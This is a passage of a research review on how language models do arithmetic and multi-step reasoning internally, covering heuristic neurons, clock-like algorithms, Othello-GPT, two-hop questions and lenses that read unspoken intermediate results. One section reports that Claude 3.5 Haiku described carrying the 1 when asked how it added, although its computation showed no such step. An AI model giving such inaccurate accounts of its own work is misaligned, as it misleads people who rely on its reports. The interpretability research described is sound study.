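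To classify the neurons automatically, the team compared the prompts that activate each neuron most with the prompts that a given rule covers. If the overlap exceeded 0.6, they counted the neuron as implementing the rule. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons implement at least one heuristic. However, a neuron can pass the test despite many exceptions to the rule, and the researchers wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, which they acknowledge is a source of human bias.

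They checked the labels with two ablation experiments. In one, they removed all the neurons of a single heuristic and tested the model on 100 prompts the heuristic covers and 100 it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered prompts fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on the others. The model still got most of the covered prompts right because several heuristics support each answer and some neurons don't respond to every prompt their heuristic covers.

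The other experiment started from individual prompts. For "226 - 68 =", the researchers used the two numbers and the answer to list the heuristics that ought to apply, then removed the neurons belonging to them. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that ought not to apply. This experiment is better evidence than the first because the researchers could predict from the labels alone which neurons a particular problem would need.

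The model's mistakes also seem to result from heuristics giving too little support to the right answer. Compared with 50 prompts that the model answered correctly, 50 that it got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

### Other formats, longer numbers and other training

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, repeated the analysis on three Llama 3 models and added two formats, Python code and word problems. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats, most strongly among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. Removing the shared neurons ruined the arithmetic in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

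For problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, they also copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit for both formats, but in different states. However, they copied activations from the later layers at the last token, where the model forms its answer, so the patch may only have copied the right answer into the failed run. The result shows that the model expresses the answer through the same neurons in both formats, but it doesn't explain why the failed run went wrong.

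The labels were less consistent across formats than the neurons. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, although the sets usually overlapped. Accuracy also varied by format, and the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, got 21% of 2,520 multiplications right when they were written in ordinary symbols, 48% as word problems and 73% as Python code. A model with a general procedure for multiplying would do equally well in each format once it had identified the two numbers. Either the small model has no such procedure or it often fails to start it.

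All of these results concern numbers that form a single token. School methods work on separate digits, but these models receive a number like 226 as one unit. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with one token per digit may work differently. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), when an answer takes several tokens, a model that groups digits has to compute each token as a sum that starts again from zero at 1,000, and networks trained from scratch on such sums develop a circular representation of numbers. When the answer fits into one token, several strategies work, and which representation develops depends on the optimiser, the method that adjusts the parameters during training.

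A small model's ability to add may not extend to longer numbers at all. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B with extra training on arithmetic. Researchers could read the last digit of each number from the model's activations, but found hardly any trace of the last digit of the sum. Improving the model's representation of the sum's last digit didn't stop accuracy from collapsing on numbers longer than those in training. This kind of failure could come from how the model represents the longer numbers or from how it adds them.

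Training can also produce a step-by-step procedure first and quicker associations later. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a transformer with 86 million parameters on written solutions that follow an Indonesian school method, working from left to right. The model first learned to follow the steps, and later began to retrieve intermediate results without working them out. Nikankin and colleagues found only heuristics in Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on general text, from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well to the finished model. The form of the training text seems to matter, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

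### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, and how it says it adds

Anthropic's researchers used an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph has two main parallel paths.

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for exactly that combination, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

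The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Haiku's answer. The researchers describe the paths as heuristics, and the feature that pairs a final 6 with a final 9 as an entry in a lookup table. Yet the combined paths give the right answer for every pair of numbers if the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum and the last digit is always right. They need no explicit carry, because the estimate already uses both numbers in full. If Llama 3.1 8B does something similar, this would explain why Sutter and colleagues could remove their supposed carry from it with almost no loss of accuracy.

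The model uses the table entry for 6 and 9 even in text that contains no written sum. The entry is active in a table of astronomical observations, where an interval starts at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number, just before the model predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The entry is part of a reusable method, so calling it a memorised answer would be misleading.

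When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. A graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of that method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add through whatever parameter adjustments improved its predictions.

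A correct explanation would not have shown that Haiku can observe its own processing, either, because any arithmetic textbook contains one. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection has to rule out answers that a model could get from the input alone. In some earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the input, and these did at least as well as the models. They conclude that there is not yet enough evidence that language models can monitor their own states, and add that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour too.

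### Adding by rotation

Numbers can also be added by rotation, as on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, which you can find by turning the hour hand from 300° through another 90°. This is addition modulo 12, which starts again from zero at 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on modular addition had learned a similar method.

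Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the Clock algorithm and set out its steps for addition modulo p. The network places each number a on a circle at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

where k is a whole number that fixes the distance between neighbouring numbers. It then adds the angles with identities such as

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

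and gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c). The score is highest when c equals a + b modulo p.

The identity requires the network to multiply two inputs, which attention makes possible. Zhong and colleagues trained a similar network whose attention was fixed, and it found a different method, which they called the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. The direction of the midpoint from the centre depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b, so the score becomes

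|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The method fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other, because the midpoint is then the centre of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Both networks learned from the same sums and gave the same answers. Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart by their logits because the Pizza network was less confident when the two numbers lay far apart on a circle. Some networks used several methods at once.

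McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a positive whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for addition modulo n, a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of n is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. Networks trained on a wide range of n used about that many.

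Language models also appear to place numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They described the activation for a number a with nine quantities, namely a itself and the pair

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with T = 10 records the last digit, and the one with T = 2 records whether the number is odd or even. Because one quantity keeps growing while the others go round, they call the shape a helix.

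They then patched this nine-number description into GPT-J in place of the full activation for the first number. The patch raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activation and 6.13 for a standard statistical compression to nine components. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 appear to combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer.

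### Whether the accounts conflict

Two studies that both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B seem at first to contradict each other. Nikankin and colleagues say that models use heuristics instead of an algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that models use the Clock algorithm.

But they may often be describing the same neurons. One team would call a neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 a heuristic about remainders, and the other would call it a wave with period 10. Similarly, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is responding to one stretch of a slow wave or a line. Haiku's two paths also fit this reading, since the growing quantity and the circle with T = 100 give the rough size of a number, and the circle with T = 10 gives its last digit. To this extent, the helix describes how a model represents numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with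 that representation.

The Clock algorithm and the bag of heuristics differ in how the model gets from a and b to a + b. In the Clock algorithm, a definite operation combines two angles, while in a bag of heuristics, many neurons each contribute a little to the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the operation in GPT-J. Finding a helix for a + b in the later layers doesn't show which account is right, because the helix represents the answer, and many neurons that favour certain remainders and ranges would also produce one. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the Clock may be one method among several. The helix for a + b had less effect on the output in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, although Llama was the most accurate, with 98% of sums right against about 80% for the others.

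The word "algorithm" adds to the confusion because a network can carry out an exact algorithm imprecisely. In theory, the Clock algorithm gives the correct sum for every pair of numbers, but GPT-J gets a fifth of these sums wrong. A set of heuristics that usually agrees with the algorithm can make the same mistakes.

### Models of a board game and of orbits

The same question arises for models that seem to have learned how a simple environment works. *Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, without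 the board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without a quarter of the possible openings did almost as well on games that began with them.

MLP probes could predict the state of nearly every square from the activations. Li and colleagues also altered the activations so that the probes classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could reach that position. So the model computes the state of the board as an intermediate result and uses it to predict moves.

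Linear probes had done badly in that study. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that they work well if they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The model represented the board relative to the player to move, which the researchers had not expected.

In 2024, a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined how Othello-GPT works out the board, in a post called *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*. They found many separate rules in its neurons, each for one local situation, such as a disc just placed on a particular square next to certain occupied squares. They found no general procedure that works the same way everywhere on the board. The model still has a usable representation of the board, which these local rules produce. The two findings are therefore compatible, although people sometimes cite them on opposite sides of a debate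 about whether such models "understand" the game.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a clearer gap between predicting orbits and learning the law behind them in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the model had learned anything like this law, they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The formulas made no physical sense and changed from one set of solar systems to another.

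Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had learned heuristics specific to its original task. This is plausible, but their test examines what the model learns from brief training on a new task, and a model might use a quantity to predict orbits without being able to apply it there. A model could also use a general algorithm without having learned Newton's law. Kepler predicted the positions of planets from the shape and timing of their orbits, decades before anyone had a law of force. A network that fitted an ellipse to the path so far and continued it would also be using a general procedure.

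### Nested sentences as a test for shortcuts

In some tasks, a behavioural test can expose a shortcut without anyone examining the activations. A reader can answer "Who chased the cat?" after "The cat that the dog chased meowed" either by analysing the grammar or by knowing that dogs chase cats. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) separates the two with sentences such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", which has the same grammar but contradicts what people know about waiters and mailmen. Its dataset contains 360 sentences, half of them plausible, with one to six nested clauses, and 9,720 questions about them.

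Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences with one or two nested clauses. With three or more clauses, they did better on the plausible sentences, and the average gap grew to more than 9 percentage points at six clauses. The gap was much wider on simple questions about who did what, as Claude's results show.

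| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simple questions | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| One nested clause, answering at once | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Six nested clauses, answering at once | 80.9% | 43.0% |
| Six nested clauses, reasoning first | 94.6% | 91.9% |

On questions about the consequences of a character's involvement, the models did worse on plausible sentences (14.8% on average) than on implausible ones (20.4%), perhaps because familiar associations led them to the wrong event.

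The growing gap is good evidence that the models rely more on meaning as the grammar gets harder, but not that they stop analysing the grammar. A sentence with six nested clauses has seven nouns and seven verbs, so guessing among them would be right about 14% of the time. Claude was still right 43% of the time when meaning was no help. The two sets of sentences also differ in more than plausibility, because many of the implausible verbs end in a preposition. This produces strings like "pedaled past whistled at taxied", where it is hard to see where one verb stops and the next begins.

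Written reasoning nearly closed Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences on simple questions, but the other two models gained more on the plausible sentences than on the implausible ones. Written reasoning also lowered Claude's score on medium-difficulty questions about implausible sentences with a single nested clause, from 95.0% to 82.5%.

Madhusudan and colleagues contrast the models with people, for whom plausibility helped at some depths and hurt at others. That comparison is weak because the researchers tested 24 volunteers on only eight sentences, so each human score is based on one sentence and 18 answers.

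### A bag of heuristics can be longer than an algorithm

A collection of heuristics may take much longer to describe than the algorithm it replaces, even though each heuristic is simple. Readers easily miss this when researchers report that a model uses heuristics instead of an algorithm, and conclude that the model's computation is simple.

A rough calculation for subtraction up to 1,000 shows the difference. Suppose 30 bits are enough to describe one of Llama3-8B's heuristic neurons, with 20 for the two ends of a range and 10 for the type of rule and its strength. Borrowing uses a table of single-digit results with and without a borrowed 1. The table has 200 entries of about 5 bits each, or about 1,000 bits in total, and the instructions for using it might take another 1,000.

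| Mechanism | Approximate description length |
|---|---|
| Table of all 501,501 answers | 5 million bits |
| 3,200 heuristics | 96,000 bits |
| Borrowing, column by column | 2,000 bits |

The bag of heuristics is about 50 times shorter than the table and about 50 times longer than the algorithm. This estimate understates the length of the heuristics, because the neurons match their labels only loosely and an exact description would have to include the exceptions. The algorithm also works for numbers of any length, while the heuristics cover only one range.

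Mistakes also make the description of a model's behaviour longer. If a model gets 98% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right, a full description has to include the 200 wrong answers. Unless these follow a pattern, listing them takes around 4,000 bits, which is more than the procedure for adding correctly takes.

What looks like thousands of separate heuristics may follow from one short formula, even if the network's implementation of it takes a long description. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, shows that a few waves shared between all the entries can represent an entire table of modular addition. The helix is an attempt at a short formula for the heuristics. But Kantamneni and Tegmark still needed 27 fitted numbers for each of 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, about 124,000 in all, and these reproduced only about 75% of the neurons' performance.

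One can also fairly object that people don't admire a computation for its length. Heuristics may well be simpler than the algorithm when measured by serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Many heuristics can act at the same time, whereas borrowing in subtraction has to proceed from right to left because each column can depend on the one before.

In Othello, too, a longer list of rules can replace a deeper computation. The rule for trapping discs takes one sentence, but it becomes 1,036 rules when written out separately for every starting square, direction and length of line. A program that applies the one-sentence rule has to check each line square by square, while a network with a neuron for each of the 1,036 cases could check them all in a single layer.

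## Intermediate steps within a single forward pass

Heuristics that work in parallel don't need each other's results, but some questions seem to require steps in a fixed order. For example, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is a two-hop question, meaning that the answer joins two facts through a middle term, Texas, that the question doesn't mention. If a model answers immediately, any trace of the middle term has to be in its activations.

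### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Texas as an intermediate step when it answers "Austin" to a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku might instead have memorised a similar sentence, or "Dallas" and "capital" might each have made "Austin" more likely. In an attribution graph of the prompt, the researchers found that features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate a group they labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both activate features that favour the output "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. The researchers conclude that Haiku performs the two steps and that the shortcut operates alongside them.

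The researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its original value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the features for Texas and Austin but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and the Austin features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku's completions were no longer capitals.

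If the model had simply memorised the sentence, there would be no reason to expect its computation to separate into parts like this. These tests don't rule out the association explanation, however, because it also involves separate contributions from "Dallas" and "capital". The representation of Texas might have been active without affecting the answer.

A further experiment directly tested whether the Texas features affect the answer. The researchers ran a matching prompt about Oakland and identified the features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". An association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so Haiku must be able to derive a capital from the state its activations represent. The same kind of swap worked with places that are not US states, though some needed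 a stronger intervention.

The swap doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the Texas features and how much on the shortcut. A strong enough change to the state features could outweigh the shortcut even if the shortcut normally contributes a lot.

An intermediate result, unlike a written step, has to affect the answer without appearing in the output. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and its graph for this prompt suggests how it uses the 9 without writing it. The features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9" by default. When other features indicate that the expression continues, the 4 + 5 features also activate the features that use 9 in the multiplication.

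The researchers also replaced individual parts of a computation. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced its antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Swapping "small" for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", and swapping the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym swap needed six times the normal activation, which took the model well outside its usual states. One important link, from the antonym features to the idea of largeness, seems to run through changes in attention, which attribution graphs don't show.

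### Rhymes chosen before the line

A model could improvise a rhyming couplet by writing most of the second line without regard to its ending, then choosing a last word that both rhymes and makes sense. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to work this way when they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" activates features for rhymes, which activate features for the candidate words. These then contribute to the choice of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

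To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green" from another poem. They repeated the intervention at each token in turn. It changed the probability of the last word only when applied at the line break, the only place where the candidate features are active.

The candidate words also affect the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which make "like" more probable earlier in the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break and let Haiku write the whole line again. The new line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases, even when the word didn't rhyme. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", one altered line ended in "verdant green".

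This is good evidence that the features at the line break control the ending. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so it is less certain how often Haiku selects an ending in advance. Haiku may have improvised the other endings, or its replacement model may have lacked features for the planned words.

The line break and the last word belong to different forward passes. Attention in later passes can read the vectors at the line break, so a candidate word can remain available without appearing in the text. Attention in each layer can read only what the layers below it have produced, so this doesn't give the model extra layers.

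### Two-hop questions without shortcuts

The Dallas and rhyme examples come from a selected set of successes, so we can't tell from them how common hidden middle steps are. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The researchers checked whether mentioning Stevie Wonder indirectly made a model recall him internally, and whether stronger recall made it use what it knew about his mother. For some types of question, they found both steps in more than 80% of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models improved only on the first step.

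Such tests can overestimate the number of hidden steps if the subject and the answer often occur together in training text. For example, a model might correctly answer that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born because it associates her with the United States, without using the middle term, 1984. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) therefore excludes every question whose subject and answer occur together in any of 4.8 billion public documents. It also excludes questions that a model still answered correctly without the subject or without the description of the middle term, and cases in which the model wrote the middle term before the answer.

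This left 7,232 questions, which they put to 41 models from nine families. They measured

latent composability = (both facts and the two-hop question right) / (both facts right)

so a model lost nothing for facts it didn't know. The results depended heavily on the middle term.

| Model, answering at once | All questions | Country as middle term | Year as middle term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
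| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. A typical year question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year of someone's birth. The overall scores are a poor measure of performance on two-hop questions in general, because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the middle term and only 166 have a country. The high scores on country questions therefore come from a small sample, though they persisted when Yang and colleagues used Google Search to look for subjects and answers that appear together anywhere on the web.

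When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, its overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. Models got almost no questions right when answering immediately but wrong when writing out their reasoning. Larger models also gained much more when they could write out their reasoning than when they had to answer immediately. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so the percentages apply to that generation.

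Average scores were about three times as high on a similar set of questions without the filtering. For 85% of the questions in an older test about celebrities, the subject and the answer appeared together at least once in a single public training corpus. That makes a shortcut possible, but it doesn't prove that a model used one.

Yang and colleagues could rule out such a link most firmly for OLMo 7B, because its developers publish the training text in order. They tested 557 versions of the model saved during training. The model got both single facts right at some stage for 110 suitable questions, and it also got the two-hop question right at some stage for 13 of these. In 12 of those 13 cases, it learned the single facts first. A small model can therefore sometimes combine two facts without having seen the subject and the answer together, but OLMo rarely did.

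### Second facts that come too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied where in the network each step takes place. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for which the middle term is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built a set of 82,020 two-hop questions and removed those that a model could answer with part of the question missing, such as the song's title or the words "the performer of" in this example.

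The researchers read the activations with a method called Patchscopes, which inserts a vector from one prompt into another. The second prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's vector with one from the two-hop question and generated three continuations for each layer where they inserted it. If any continuation was about John Lennon, they counted the original vector as encoding him.

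The table gives the average layer at which each term first became readable, for questions the models answered correctly.

| Model | Layers | Middle term, at "Imagine" | Middle term, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
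| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, Lennon appears at "Imagine" in an earlier layer than Ono does at the last token. Biran and colleagues also found signs of relevant information moving from "Imagine" to the last token in 78 to 97% of the correct cases, mostly in the middle layers. They conclude that the models resolve the first hop early and the second later.

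The results at the last token fit this account less well, because in three of the six models the middle term became readable later on average than the answer. This may be an artefact, since each average includes only the cases in which the method found the term. Another possible explanation is that the second hop uses information about Lennon that Patchscopes can't decode as his name.

Biran and colleagues then examined questions that a model got wrong even though it had learned both facts. They suspected that the model identified the middle term too late, when the remaining layers no longer contained the second fact. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same token and let the forward pass continue. This "back-patching" lets the model use its lower layers again. At least one such patch produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the failures,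 depending on the model and the token.

That range overstates how reliably back-patching helps, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as corrected if any pair worked. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such pairs, so some successes may be luck. The middle term appeared later in failures than in successes for four of the six models but slightly earlier for the other two, so failures did not always go with a late first hop.

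A controlled experiment supports the idea that facts can be in the wrong layers. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, as well as 273,600 two-hop questions. These questions used 95% of the facts (the "practised" facts) and left out the other 5% (the "isolated" facts).

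| First fact | Second fact | Standard model on new two-hop questions | Model that runs its layers twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Some improvement, later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could answer direct questions about the isolated facts, but it couldn't use them for the second hop. Zhang and colleagues traced this failure to where the model finds facts. When it answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. From the fifth layer onwards, a linear map reproduced this conversion almost exactly. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the first fact, so the upper layers have to find the second. They had learned to do this only for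 facts used as second hops in training.

The remedy was to run the same four layers twice, feeding the output of the first run into the second. A fact learned once is then available for both hops, much as back-patching lets a model use its lower layers a second time. The gains were smaller on real facts from Wikidata written in ordinary language. With a Llama-style design, accuracy was 74% when only the second fact was isolated and 62% when both were.

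The behaviour of an eight-layer model trained on invented facts suggests why countries might work so much better than years as middle terms, although that model is very different from GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues speculate that training text more often presents facts about countries together or in combination. If so, the upper layers of large models would have been trained more on retrieving those facts from an intermediate result. Nobody has confirmed this in the models that showed the difference.

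### When the answer appears before the middle terms

If models resolve hops one after another, the middle terms should become readable before the answer, however many hops there are. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested this in GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B by applying Patchscopes to questions with two, three or four hops. The set included 1,214 questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly, 275 of them with four hops.

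With two hops, the terms appeared in the expected order. In Llama3-8B, the middle term became readable at the question's subject at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer became readable at the last token at layer 10.1. With four hops, the order reversed, with the answer appearing at layer 4.2 and the first middle term at 5.6. In the unfiltered results for GPT-J, the first middle term still came before the final answer on four-hop questions, at layer 5.4 compared with 9.5.

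The paper proposes that early layers recall many facts related to the question, including some that belong to later hops, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer from them. It compares the early recall to an intuition about the answer. On this view, a neat sequence of hops is only the most common pattern in two-hop questions.

To test whether these early answers influence the output, the researchers also replaced single activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, especially with more hops. In Llama3-8B, early activations at the last few tokens mattered much less, even though that model had the clear reversal on four-hop questions. Its early answers may therefore contribute little to the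 output.

An association between the subject and the answer would also make the answer readable early, so the reversal doesn't show that Llama3-8B skips the middle steps. It may run a shortcut and a slower sequence of steps in parallel, as Haiku does for Dallas. The experiments show that these two models don't always work through the steps in strict order, and the researchers make no claim about larger models.

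### Unspoken intermediate results

More recent work on Anthropic's models has found intermediate results that appear in the expected order. It uses a new way of reading activations, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the Jacobian lens. Unlike the logit lens, it first translates a vector h from a middle layer into the form that the last layer uses:

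lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where norm and W are the same as in the logit lens and J is a matrix specific to the layer. J records how a small change in each number of h affects the final vectors at that token and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The result is a list of words that h tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens partway through the word "crookedly". The first relevant words were "arithmetic" and "math", followed by "nine", the value of 3², and in later layers "seven", the answer. In the last few layers, the lens returned only the next piece of "crookedly". Neither number was in the prompt as a word, and the model wrote neither.

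The model appears to do a two-step calculation within a single forward pass while also performing an unrelated task. In repeated trials, the target concept almost never appeared when the model was not told to think about it, but appeared at a substantial rate when it was. The rate tended to rise with model size. The concept still appeared sometimes when the model was told to ignore it.

The sequence from "nine" to "seven" doesn't by itself show that the model used the nine. Other experiments in the paper do show that the concepts that appear in the lens can affect what the model does. When the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the answer changed to "Rugby". They also split each concept's activation into a part that the lens can express as a few words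 and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that these expressible parts work like a global workspace, an idea from neuroscience about how the brain shares information between specialised processes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the contrast with people, who adjust their posture without noticing but can describe and reason about a plan to go shopping. According to the paper, a model with its workspace suppressed still writes fluently and draws many inferences, but it struggles with more complex internal reasoning.

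A model can have information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet continued a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared only when Sonnet had to answer a question about the time of the events. The lens is also limited to concepts that a single token can express, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

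The choice of method can change the apparent order of the steps. The tuned lens also translates vectors layer by layer, but its developers train it to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer on problems with intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out. Patchscopes passes a vector through further layers, which could compute something that the vector doesn't yet contain, so its layer numbers are uncertain evidence about when a model reaches each step.

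### Tracking rearrangements

The intermediate steps of a model's computation can differ from those a person would take. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this with lists of rearrangements of three or five objects, like the boxes and balls used to explain serial depth. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, mostly Pythia-160M, on a million lists of 100 rearrangements, holding back a tenth for analysis. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current order of the objects.

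A person would update the order after each rearrangement. A model that did the same, handling one rearrangement per layer, would need about 100 layers, but Pythia-160M has 12. The researchers found no evidence of such step-by-step tracking. The models instead learned one of two other procedures.

The first, which they call the associative algorithm, combines neighbouring stretches of the list. After layer l, the vector at position t represents the combined effect of the last 2ˡ rearrangements:

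h(t, l) = the combination of rearrangements t − 2ˡ + 1 to t

For the eighth rearrangement in a list, the first layer combines rearrangements 7 and 8, the second covers 5 to 8, and the third covers all eight. Seven layers are enough for a list of 100. This is essentially the pairing method that theorists had already described, but the model learned it in training rather than having it built in.

In the second procedure, the model first works out whether the rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, as in the light-switch problem. Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps, and for a given rearrangement the number of swaps is always even or always odd. With five objects, this heuristic reduces the 120 possible orders to 60. The model then chooses among those with a more structured procedure that combines stretches of the list.

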